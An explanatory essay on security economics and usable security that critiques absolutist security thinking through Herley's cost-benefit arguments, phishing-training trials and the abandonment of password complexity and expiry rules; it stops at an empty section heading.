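# Security economics and usable security against absolutist security thinking

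## What is absolutist security thinking?

Absolutist security thinking is the view that a computer system is either secure or it is not, and that the people responsible for it must close any known way in, however much money or effort that takes. No useful computer can be perfectly protected from people who would read or alter its information, or cut off access to it, without permission, so those responsible for one have to decide how much protection is enough. Since at least the 1990s, a loose collection of researchers, many of them security specialists, have argued that the absolutist view wastes money and effort and sometimes leaves people less safe. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, because some researchers think about its safety in the same way.

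Few people would endorse absolutism if it were stated explicitly. It grows out of a skill that nearly everyone in the field values, including critics of absolutism.

### The security mindset

The security mindset is the habit of looking at a system by asking how someone could make it fail. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, gave a well-known description of it in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008). His first example is a children's ant farm that came with a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the company mailed the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He reacted the same way to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He saw that he could paint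 it on someone else's valuables and call the police to claim them as his own.

Engineers ask how to make a thing work, but Schneier thinks few of them naturally ask how to make it fail. He blames this for much of the bad security in voting machines, payment cards and medical devices.

Noticing a weakness is different from deciding what to do about it, as another of Schneier's examples shows. A student in a security course at the University of Washington collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. On the class blog, she described the weakness, speculated about how a thief might use it, and asked whether the lax procedure might make sense for the dealership anyway. Schneier was curious about the dealer's liability and insurance, but he considered such questions a matter of domain expertise. For him, the important thing was to notice the security and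 question it. Yet demanding identification from every customer causes queues and irritation, and the security mindset can't determine whether that is better than the occasional stolen car. Much of what the critics complain about happens when people assume, without further argument, that a weakness must be fixed because someone has noticed it.

There is a serious case for making that jump. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to Schneier published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, discusses oddities that an adversary can cause but that do no direct damage. Companies sending automatic email often gave a return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and received the mail sent there, including bounced messages with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The senders could have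 avoided this by thinking carefully about what might go astray, or by refusing on principle to leave the oddity in place. The reply argues that refusing always works, even for people not clever enough to foresee the harm. That is persuasive when the repair is easy, as it was here, since the senders needed only an address at a domain they controlled. It is much less persuasive when closing the hole costs more than the expected loss.

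### Threat models

To judge whether a security hole matters, a defender needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. *Your Security Plan*, a public guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains the method using a house as its example. The householder lists what is worth protecting, perhaps jewelry, passports and photographs, and who might take it, including burglars, roommates and guests. The householder then asks how likely a theft is, how bad it would be, how much trouble is worth taking to prevent it, and who could help. Someone with valuable possessions and few burglaries nearby may not want to spend much on a lock. If break-ins are common, the same person should buy the best lock on the market and consider an alarm, though neither would stop a roommate.

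"Secure" means secure against somebody. Threat modeling also separates what could happen from what is likely to happen. EFF points out that a building could collapse in San Francisco or Stockholm, but the risk is far greater in San Francisco because it has earthquakes. In its glossary entry *Threat model*, EFF says that protecting against every kind of trick or adversary is impossible. But it acknowledges that many people find certain threats unacceptable at any likelihood.

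### The binary model

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley formalized the absolutist stance in order to criticize it. His model has one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who has a list of Q attacks. Herley assumes for the moment that the list is finite and known to both, though he admits this is unrealistic.

If Alice blocks all Q attacks, Mallory cannot get in, so blocking everything is sufficient. Assuming Mallory keeps trying until he succeeds or runs out of attacks, he will get in if she has left even one unblocked, so blocking everything is also necessary. Alice is then either safe or not, depending only on whether she has blocked every attack, which is why Herley calls this a binary view of security. The model leaves out the value of Alice's property, the cost of an attack to Mallory, and how he chose her.

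Absolutist statements were easy for Herley to find. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, opens *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (2011) by saying that a secure system "must defend against all possible attacks—including those unknown to the defender." Charles and Shari Pfleeger's textbook *Security in Computing* has a "Principle of Easiest Penetration," under which defenders should assume that an intruder will try "any available means" of getting in. In the opening chapter, *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, they illustrate it with a robber who ignores a two-inch metal door because a window gives easier access. They also describe a wireless system's chief designer who, on hearing of a flaw, replied that the attack would work but that no attacker would try it, and they tell readers not to believe that for a minute.

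Blocking every possible attack is good advice for a student learning to think like a burglar, but Herley objects to applying it to everybody at once. He counted two billion internet users. If each must block every attack, each must be facing a persistent attacker, and there are nowhere near two billion of those. Even with two million attackers, about a third of his estimate of the number of software developers in the world, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The model therefore cannot describe all targets, though it may describe some.

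Herley's first objection is that, on this view, partial effort counts for nothing. An Alice who blocks 99 attacks out of 100 is exactly as exposed as one who blocks none, so the marginal benefit of almost every security measure is zero. Herley quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson: "There's no resting place on the road to perfection." Lampson (2009), in *Usable Security*, was complaining that experts always have one more plausible threat that demands one more defense. He advised giving up on perfection and focusing on essentials.

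Some systems do behave as the binary model predicts. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) gives the example of a medieval city under siege, in which each family maintains and guards one stretch of the wall. The city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. But if champions settle disputes by single combat, the outcome depends on the most valiant knight, and in a war of attrition it depends on everyone's combined efforts. Software security also varies in this way, since one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while the work of many testers adds up. Applying the binary model everywhere assumes that every defense is only as strong as its weakest part.

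Herley also argues that absolutism makes trade-offs impossible. If every defense is necessary, nobody has grounds for calling one threat bigger than another, so an absolutist cannot even say that keylogging (using software to record what a person types) is a bigger threat than shoulder surfing (watching the person type). He concludes that people who hold this binary view have nothing constructive to contribute when someone has to choose.

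Alice had a finite, published list of attacks to defend against. She would be worse off in reality, where nobody can list every possible attack, since the number keeps growing and some are surely unknown to defenders. If doing less than everything amounts to doing nothing, and nobody can do everything, she might as well not start.

Finally, most users ignore most security precautions and yet are not regularly harmed. Herley writes that if the binary model were true of everyone, it would be hard to explain why everyone is not hacked every day.

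The complaints about partial effort, trade-offs and unknown attacks show that the model is useless as a guide for anyone who cannot block everything, but not that it is false. Someone singled out by a determined, well-funded enemy may be in exactly Alice's position. The evidence that most people are not in that position is the head count and the careless users who go unharmed. The head count is not enough by itself, because one criminal can send a fraudulent link to millions, and Herley accepts that everyone must defend against such mass-produced attacks. The unharmed users are stronger evidence, although people who escape "regular" harm could still suffer harm that is rare and severe.

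Lampson credits deterrence for people's safety. He argues that burglars leave most houses alone because even a small chance of jail makes burglary uneconomic, not because front-door locks would stop them. He admits that deterrence works badly on the internet, where culprits are hard to find. Herley argues that a criminal who is after money must expect to gain more than the attack costs. On either explanation, much of people's safety comes from factors that the binary model leaves out.

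### An absolute rule with a vague exception

Herley acknowledges that his target might look like a straw man, since nobody seriously believes that all effort short of perfection is wasted. He doubts that even the researchers he quotes hold a strictly binary view, and they do not. Schneider immediately adds that defenders have limited resources and typically prepare only for attacks they know about. He wants a body of general laws about which defenses stop which classes of attack, but he denies that such a science would amount to absolute security. He compares cybersecurity to good health and says it will never be a solved problem.

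The Pfleegers also qualify their Principle of Easiest Penetration with a Principle of Adequate Protection, under which people should protect computer items only until the items lose their value, and to a degree consistent with that value. Their example is a set of government economic statistics due for release in 24 hours. A trader who saw the figures early could profit from them, but after the release they are no longer secret. A scheme that takes an outsider more than 24 hours to break is therefore good enough, even if it is easy to break given more time.

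Herley's main complaint is about how the two principles fit together. The absolute principle is a clear call to action, but the qualification that defenders cannot stop everything is too vague to help them choose what to neglect. In his words, "we lack clarity as to when to abandon" the traditional model and what to put in its place. This seems fair. The statistics example has a clear answer only because the secret has a known expiry date. The Pfleegers concede that the value of data is often difficult to measure, and even an exact value would not show how likely an attack is. Absolutism in this sense is more a default than a doctrine, because a defender who has just found a weakness, and has no stated rule for when it may stand, will tend to fall back on the absolute principle.

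In the abstract of *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calls the traditional security model "appropriate in high-assurance settings" but criticizes its use against financially motivated crime on the internet. He also says that a defender could not neglect any defense if the asset were infinitely valuable or if attacks cost nothing. He thinks neither is ever true of cybercrime.

### The critics and their vocabulary

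Three groups of critics have tried to supply the missing rule, or at least the basis for one. Researchers in usable security study how people cope with protective measures. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, argued that employees get around password rules largely because the rules are unworkable and nobody has explained them. Security economists study who bears the losses from a failure, and Anderson and Moore hold that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Advocates of risk management want defenders to estimate losses and budget against them as insurers do. Blakley began *The Measure of Information Security is Dollars* with an "obituary" for the traditional approach. Many of the economists want much more security from software companies, so the critics are not all arguing for less.

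Security economics and usable security both use the idea of expected loss, which comes from outside computing. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability over a stated period. If a $2,000 laptop has a 3 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the expected loss is $60. A cable lock that costs $20 a year and cuts the chance to 1 percent reduces the expected loss by $40, so it is worth buying. A guarded locker that costs $100 a year and removes the risk reduces the expected loss by $60, so it is not worth buying. A strict absolutist would reject the lock because theft is still possible and choose the locker because it is not. Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* traces a legal version of this comparison to Judge Learned Hand, who proposed in a 1947 case that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the injury times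 its gravity.

Calculating loss as chance times expense has known weaknesses. Lampson, who also defines loss this way, says the figures are usually unknown and people seldom try to estimate them. Soo Hoo warns that a single number doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones. A thousand incidents a year at $100 each and a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of losing $10 million both come to an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A company might absorb the small incidents but not survive the large one.

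An externality is a cost that one person's action imposes on someone else. Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, applies the idea to software vendors. A vendor deciding how carefully to write its code considers the expense of patches, some bad press and perhaps a few lost sales, but not the money its customers spend protecting themselves from the flaws. Individuals also disregard costs that fall on others. Anderson and Moore report the economist Hal Varian's 2000 observation that a consumer might well pay $20 to stop a virus from trashing his own hard disk, but not to stop his machine from attacking somebody else's website.

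In these examples the externality leads to too little security, but externalities can also lead to too much. A security department that adds a new rule gets the credit if the rule prevents a break-in, while the rest of the staff lose time following it. Lampson thinks that most of the burden of security is the time people spend resetting passwords, answering warnings and finding workarounds to do their jobs, and that organizations do not measure this time.

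## Is it rational to ignore security advice?

People who ignore security advice may be careless, or they may have judged that following it is not worth the trouble. Security departments in the 1990s tended to assume carelessness. Adams and Sasse tested this assumption by asking people why they broke password rules. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from one technology company, and held 30 interviews there and at a construction company.

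Half the respondents admitted writing their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Many blamed the password rules. The technology company required individual passwords for teamwork, where staff wanted shared ones. The construction company used group passwords even for personal material such as email, which its staff rejected just as firmly. Yet most people took care when they saw a reason to. Threats were obvious at the construction company, and staff there guarded their own passwords very well. Elsewhere people had to guess at the danger, and one manager thought hacking was not a problem because he had never seen any.

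For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the burdens and benefits of compliance for themselves and, as they saw them, for the company. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a threshold of effort, after which compliance falls. They advised managers to treat employees' willingness to comply like any other budget, because a rule that uses it up on a minor risk leaves less for a serious one.

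### Herley's arithmetic

Interviews can show that people weigh effort against benefit, but not that they get the answer right. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that on the whole they do. Suppose that a fraction p of users fall victim to some attack each year, and that each victim suffers harm H. Advice that lowers the fraction by Δp saves the average user Δp × H a year. Herley's rule is that advice does more good than harm only if

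cost of following the advice < Δp × H.

He thinks security experts usually apply a much weaker test, under which any advice that reduces risk at all is good. They can do so only because they treat users' time as free.

His first example is an attack that hits 1 percent of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than the attack, even if it works perfectly.

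The same reasoning applies to phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful links. Herley and a colleague had estimated direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for about 2.7 minutes (Herley prints 2.6). Anti-phishing advice that takes each person longer than that per year therefore costs more than the money it could save.

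Users at the time were advised to check web addresses, which took considerable time. Experts first told them to distrust addresses made up of numbers. Criminals then registered misspelled company names, so users had to watch for typing errors. Later, criminals put the real company's address in front of their own, so users had to learn to read addresses from right to left. Even users who learned all this could be misled, since some honest banks used addresses that did not contain the bank's name.

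Herley assumed that the checking took a minute a day. Valuing time at twice the minimum wage, he estimated that it would cost the country $15.9 billion a year. He also assumed that phishing caught 0.37 percent of users each year and, again, that each victim spent ten hours cleaning up. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year, worth $96 million in total. Following the advice would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long.

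Herley's inputs are rough, but even if phishing losses were ten times his estimate, spending a minute a day on precautions would still cost more than it saved. The result is much less certain for advice that takes very little time, such as changing a setting once. Herley says that most advice brings some benefit, but he wants experts to drop advice that is no longer worth following and to rank the rest, since nobody can follow all of it. The US government's computer emergency team was then offering users 51 tips, each with at least a page of explanation.

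### Worst case and average case

Herley traces much of the disagreement between experts and users to two ways of describing the same harm. Experts describe the harm to a victim, H, while the average user experiences p × H, where p is the share of users who become victims. H is larger by a factor of 1/p, so the rarer the attack, the more the expert's description exaggerates the danger to an ordinary person. For phishing, p is 0.0037, so the factor is 270, and the ten hours a victim loses average out to 2.2 minutes per user.

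Spending more than the average loss can be sensible if it prevents a loss one could not bear, which is why people buy fire insurance. Ten hours of dealing with a bank is hardly such a loss. An emptied savings account might be, but US rules limited a customer's liability for most unauthorized electronic transfers to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days, even if the customer had been negligent, and major banks promised to refund the whole amount. Where customers lack this protection, Herley's averages are a poorer guide to what a careful person should do.

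Herley also draws a stronger conclusion, that users understand the risks better than the people who try to educate them. Adams and Sasse, by contrast, found users badly informed and wanted security departments to tell them more. Herley argues persuasively that the experts lacked evidence. He admits, for example, that nobody knew how many accounts criminals took over because of weak or reused passwords. But the experts' ignorance doesn't show that users knew better. Most people won't notice an attack that catches one person in 270 each year, whether or not it is worth guarding against, and the manager in Adams and Sasse's study would have been just as confident in either case.

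### Certificate warnings

Herley's boldest claim is about browsers' certificate warnings. A website that encrypts its traffic presents a certificate, a digital document used to verify its identity. The browser warns the user if the certificate has expired, belongs to a different site, or is signed only by the site itself. These warnings are meant to expose man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone on the network poses as the site. In 2009, Firefox users who wanted to continue had to click through two pages of warnings and then fetch and view the certificate.

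Herley looked for people whom certificate warnings had saved from harm and found no evidence of any. Almost none of the phishing sites reported to the PhishTank database used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones, so none of them set off a warning. Almost all the warnings that people saw came from honest sites with badly maintained certificates. He concluded that, to a good approximation, 100 percent of certificate errors were false alarms. If so, p is close to zero, and under his rule users should spend almost no effort on them.

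Herley's evidence is weaker than his claim that 100 percent of certificate warnings are false alarms. PhishTank listed fake sites, whereas certificates guard against interference with the connection to a real one. If a warning stopped a man-in-the-middle attack, there would be no victim and quite possibly no record. Herley also had no count of browser warnings by cause, which he would need to support a figure of 100 percent.

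Herley also says that criminals did without certificates to avoid the risk of a warning. If so, the warnings did some good by deterring criminals from using false certificates, even though users never saw a true warning. Criminals could still use unencrypted pages, however, and Herley cites studies in which few users noticed that the lock icon was missing. He accepts that false alarms are no reason to abolish certificates.

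Herley's point about attention is more convincing. People who repeatedly see a warning when nothing is wrong learn to dismiss it, and will probably dismiss the rare true one too. In a survey he cites of more than 400 users, most ignored certificate warnings in a wide variety of conditions.

### Do people weigh the costs?

Because users rejected advice that was not worth following, Herley inferred that they were making a sensible calculation. But they might have rejected it out of laziness and been right by luck. To distinguish these explanations, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them simulated bank accounts holding up to $5 of real money. Participants had to log in every day to keep the money or to earn more.

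When participants signed up, the site showed them their chance of being hacked, which was 1, 20 or 50 percent. It offered them two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent to their phone as well as a password, and listed the share of hacks this would stop as either 50 or 90 percent. A script then "hacked" accounts at the stated odds, and the owner of a hacked account lost everything in it.

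The researchers called a choice utility-optimal if it left the participant better off on average, counting time at $4.97 an hour. Two-factor authentication was worth 2.5 cents with a 1 percent risk and 50 percent protection, and $2.25 with a 50 percent risk and 90 percent protection. Of the 125 people who finished the first round, 48 percent chose optimally. Of the 107 who finished a second round, 58 percent did. People did better when the risk was higher. In the first round, 63 percent chose optimally in the riskiest conditions, compared with 33 percent in the safest.

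Redmiles and colleagues describe their participants as boundedly rational, able to take some of the costs and risks into account. But there were only two options, so random choices would have been right about half the time, and participants did no better than that in the first round. The stronger evidence for calculation is that participants told of a higher risk or a more effective defense were more likely to turn the defense on. Habit mattered more, with first-round choices accounting for about 35 percent of the variation in the second round.

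The mistakes also fit poorly with Herley's account. He describes users who reject protection that isn't worthwhile, but in the safest conditions, where two-factor authentication was never worth using, most people were too cautious and turned it on. This may be partly because the site offered it at sign-up and clearly explained what it did. Everyday security advice seldom includes either the risk or the benefit.

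Redmiles and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the effect of Mechanical Turk offering two-factor authentication. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that a quarter of workers had a 20 percent yearly risk of being hacked and the rest a 1 percent risk. For every 1,000 workers, making everybody use two-factor authentication would cost $275 of time a week and save $148. If only the workers who would benefit used it, the cost would be $32 and the saving $128. The advice was worthwhile for some workers but wasteful when applied to all of them, as Herley's rule would also predict.

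### Harm to other people

The calculations so far have mainly counted what happens to the person who takes the risk. The main reply to Herley is that a compromised machine or account also harms other people, as in Varian's example of the virus. Breaches of medical records are another example. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports that US healthcare organizations suffered more than 725 large data breaches in 2023, covering over 133 million records. Phishing causes only some of these breaches, but when it does, most of the harm falls on the patients and very little on the employee who clicked.

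Herley doesn't address this objection directly, but his method allows for an answer. He adds up costs and benefits over all users, so the total should include the harm one person's carelessness does to others, along with everyone's effort. However, his phishing figures include only the money stolen and the victims' own time.

By his numbers, phishing catches about 666,000 of the 180 million users each year, or 0.37 percent. Stolen money and cleanup cost about $235 per victim, while a minute a day from every user is worth about $24,000 per victim. For the advice to break even, the missing harm to others would have to be about a hundred times the harm to the victims, even if checking addresses stopped phishing completely.

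That much harm to others seems unlikely when people read personal email at home, but it is more plausible at work. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, cite attacks in 2022 and 2023 by the group Scattered Spider, which compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organizations. The attacks cost the casino company MGM Resorts an estimated $100 million, or about $10,000 for every account compromised across all the organizations. This is an extreme case, and the average phishing victim causes far less damage. But advice that wastes a home user's time could still be worth following for someone whose account gives access to a company's network.

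The objection weakens Herley's claim about overall harm more than his claim about rationality. Someone who cares only about their own interests has no reason to follow advice that protects strangers, so users who ignore it may still be acting rationally in the economist's narrow sense. Whether ignoring the advice leaves everyone better off depends on harm that Herley did not measure.

### Does phishing training work?

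The benefit of security advice is Δp multiplied by H, so even when H is large, the advice does little good if Δp is close to zero. Phishing training is a good test because many employers require it and can measure the results. In embedded training, employers send employees fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page of instruction. Herley praised a similar scheme in 2009 because it taught people who had fallen for a scam without taking time from anyone else.

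Ho and colleagues studied a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, covering 19,789 employees and eight monthly campaigns of simulated phishing emails between January and October 2023. The center randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page that was either general or tailored to the email they had just fallen for, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. The center also varied the order in which people received ten different emails, so that an unusually convincing one would not distort the comparison.

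Trained employees did slightly better than the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 percent), and their failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

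Ho and colleagues also examined the compulsory annual security course. Employees who had finished it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because every employee had to take the course, so there was no untrained group.

An improvement of 1.7 points is better than nothing for some purposes. If a tenth of the staff would otherwise fall for an email, it cuts the number of clicks from about 2,000 to about 1,650. But an attacker who needs only one password to get into a hospital network gains almost as much from 1,650 clicks as from 2,000. The binary model, the all-or-nothing view of security that Herley rejects, is therefore close to the truth in this case.

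One reason for the small effect is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who were shown one but did not finish. Ho and colleagues caution that the people who finish may simply be more conscientious. Employees who completed several plain-text pages were more likely to click afterward, perhaps because only people who keep clicking are shown several.

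Other large workplace studies also found little benefit from phishing training. An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. In the group offered voluntary training after clicking on a fake phishing email, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the group not offered it.

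Rozema and Davis tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company and found no significant effect from either a recorded lecture or a lecture with exercises. Only 462 were in the untrained group, because regulations required the company to train nearly everyone. With around a tenth of people clicking, chance alone could shift that group's result by two or three percentage points. The study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego, so it is evidence only against a large benefit.

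*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, March 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university ran among 19,341 faculty and staff from 2016 to 2020. People clicked on a fake email 20 percent of the time if they had clicked on the previous one, and 9 percent of the time if they had not. After adjusting for lasting differences between people, the researchers estimated that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Most of the repeat clicking came from some people being more prone to click.

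Everyone who clicked in that study also saw a training page, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the training from the effect of the mistake. But the content of the page seemed to matter. Pages that explained how scams play on emotion, or that urged people to report suspicious messages, largely removed the tendency to click again. People who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that making a mistake without consequences may embolden them.

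Some reports on training are more favorable. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) found that during a year of continuous training at one organization, the share of employees who fell for simulated attacks dropped from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports a much larger claim by KnowBe4, which sells such training, that African organizations can cut susceptibility by 79 percent in a year. Both figures track click rates over time. In San Diego the rate ranged from 2 to 31 percent depending only on which email was sent, so a falling rate is weak evidence that training works unless untrained people received the same messages in the same months.

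Clicks may also be the wrong thing to count. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which concluded that organizations should also measure how many people give away their passwords and how many report the message. In the university data, 12.5 percent of emails led to a click, but where the fake site asked for a password, only 3 percent led to someone entering one. Reports can protect people who have not yet opened the message. Rozema and Davis found that in 36 to 55 percent of their comparisons, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it, although training did not significantly improve this.

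Ho and colleagues think that organizations with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical defenses. One of their suggestions is a password manager, which stores passwords and fills them in only on the correct site. This automates address checking, which Herley thought took too much effort for people to do themselves.

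## Why were password complexity and expiry rules abandoned?

For decades, organizations told people to mix letters, digits and symbols in their passwords and to change them every few months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for US federal agencies, now forbids both rules. Its reasons are largely those that critics of absolutism would give, namely that the rules burdened everybody and stopped few attacks.

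### Where the rules came from

Password complexity and expiry rules predate NIST's version of them. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, traces many of them to a password guideline that the US Department of Defense (1985) published when computers faced different threats. The Department of Energy (1999) required new passwords at least every six months. An undated US military security control on the website STIG Viewer requires mixed character types and a new password every 90 days. Each new password must change at least four characters and can't repeat any of the last ten passwords.

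NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2004) spread the rules much further. According to Reilly's *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (2017), Bill Burr wrote the appendix that recommended a range of characters and a change every 90 days. Gizmodo reports that he relied mostly on a white paper from the 1980s. In 2017, aged 72 and retired, he told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." He complained in the interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So*, that people simply changed Pa55word!1 to Pa55word!2.

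The main requirements were less crude than Burr's apology suggests. The 2006 edition of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* set four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an online attacker who knew only the username could have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the password over its lifetime. At the next level, the limit was 1 in 16,384. The requirements for these two levels mention neither character types nor regular changes. But an organization could meet the limits by making passwords harder to guess, slowing the guessing, or making passwords expire sooner.

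California State University San Marcos combined all three. One of the configurations it listed as meeting NIST's lowest level required an eight-character password with composition rules (rules about which types of character it must contain), a 90-day lifetime, and a 25-minute lockout after three failed logins. An attacker who guessed continuously for 90 days would get about 15,500 tries. To keep the chance of success below 1 in 1,024, the password had to be as hard to guess as a random choice from about 16 million possibilities.

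CSUSM also accepted a 180-day password lifetime if the lockout lasted 50 minutes, which again allows about 15,500 tries. Against this kind of attack, making everybody change passwords twice as often gave no more protection than doubling the lockout time.

### Online and offline guessing

The university's calculation covers only online guessing, in which the attacker types guesses into the real login page and the site can count them. In offline guessing, the attacker has already stolen the site's password file. A well-run site stores each password as a hash, a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, so the attacker hashes guesses on their own computer and looks for a match, where the site can't lock them out.

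In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the current NIST rules, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) say that offline attackers can try many billions of passwords a second, and that passwords must be orders of magnitude more complex to resist them than to resist online guessing alone. At 10 billion tries a second, an attacker could try 16 million possible passwords in less than two thousandths of a second.

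Extra strength makes more work for the user but adds very little safety in the wide range between passwords that can withstand online guessing and those that can withstand offline guessing. Suppose a complexity rule raises the number of tries an attacker needs from a million to a billion. An online attacker who gets 100 tries will almost certainly fail in either case. An offline attacker making 10 billion tries a second will succeed in a tenth of a second instead of a ten-thousandth.

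This reasoning assumes that the site hashes its passwords with a fast method. With a slow method that allows only 10,000 tries a second, a billion tries would take 28 hours. A thief with a million accounts would probably give up on most passwords of that strength, so the extra complexity would have some value. Even then, the site's engineers can get the same benefit by making the hashing slower, which requires nothing of users.

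A password usually needs length to survive a fast offline attack. Eight characters chosen at random from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a US keyboard would last about a week at 10 billion tries a second, while fifteen random lowercase letters would last about 5,000 years. Length can therefore add much more strength than variety, although real passwords are cracked much sooner because people don't choose them at random.

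In a 2011 study that NIST cites on the importance of length, Komanduri and colleagues had people create passwords under different composition policies. A 16-character minimum with no other rule produced less predictable passwords than an eight-character minimum with a full set of character requirements. People also found the 16-character policy easier to use.

Composition rules also add less protection than expected because people follow them in predictable ways. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of a user who would have chosen "password". If the rules require a capital letter and a number, this user is likely to choose "Password1", or "Password1!" if they also require a symbol. Attackers know this and try such passwords early, so counting the possible combinations greatly overstates the protection. Complexity also doesn't help against phishing or software that records keystrokes,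 because the attacker gets the whole password.

### Can frequent changes outrun the attacker?

One of the two purposes of expiry rules was to replace a password before an attacker had time to guess it, which made sense when computers were slow. Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues note in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (2018) that cracking a password would have taken several months when the policies first appeared, so a monthly change might have seemed a reasonable defense.

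Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) calculated how much such changes can help. Suppose that an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. Now divide the year into k equal periods, with a new random password in each. The attacker can try only 1/k of the possibilities in each period, and so has a 1 − 1/k chance of missing that period's password. The chance of missing all of them is (1 − 1/k)^k, so

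chance of finding at least one password = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k.

Quarterly changes (k = 4) reduce the attacker's chance from 100 percent to 68 percent, and monthly changes reduce it to 65 percent. Even daily changes leave it at about 63 percent, the limit as k grows.

Expiry does no better against other attackers. An attacker who can search a tenth of the possible passwords in a year has a 10 percent chance of success if the password stays the same and a 9.6 percent chance if it changes quarterly. An attacker who can search all of them in a month will find each quarterly password before it expires. The formula also overstates the benefit of expiry, since it assumes that each new password is random and unrelated to the last.

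### Guessing the next password

The other purpose of expiry was to lock out an attacker who already had the password. This can work only if the attacker can't guess the new password from the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether an attacker could do so at the University of North Carolina, where the main login system required a new password every three months. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and users could not reuse one within a year.

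The university gave the researchers hashes of successive passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts. They cracked as many as they could, and for 7,752 accounts they had an old password from which to try to guess a later one. They then listed 534 small changes that people might make to a password, such as replacing one digit with another ("tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2"), capitalizing a letter, or moving a block of characters ("$steve27" to "27$steve").

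Their program applied up to three of these changes in a row. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the accounts to try the most successful combinations first, and tested it on the remaining fifth. It found the later password in 41 percent of accounts, taking an average of under three seconds per password found on an ordinary processor of the time.

That attack was offline. For online guessing, the researchers used a short list of the 50 most successful changes. Trying these one at a time broke 17 percent of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average. With a strict limit of five guesses, the best version of the attack broke 13 percent of accounts, and with ten guesses it broke 18 percent.

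The sample probably makes people look somewhat more predictable than they were, because it leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not crack. If the attack would have failed on all of those accounts, the offline figure would drop from 41 to about 31 percent. But the researchers wrote their list of simple changes by hand, and a better list might break more.

Zhang and colleagues also found that stronger passwords did not consistently lead to safer replacements. When they divided the accounts into fifths by estimated password strength, the offline attack broke 54 percent of accounts in the weakest fifth and 22 percent in the next, but between 40 and 44 percent in each of the three strongest. They suggest that people who have worked hard to invent a good password may not want to do it again three months later. If so, complexity rules undermine expiry rules, though the researchers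 say this needs further testing.

Expiry still has some value despite these results. Even offline, the attack failed on 59 percent of the accounts, and a thief who stole one of those passwords would have lost access at the next change. But if thefts happen at random moments, a 90-day rule leaves a thief an average of 45 days, which is plenty of time to empty an account or copy its contents. Expiry mainly hinders an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed for months and cannot guess the next password. That may matter to an organization worried about spies but seldom to an online shop.

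### Do expiry rules make passwords worse?

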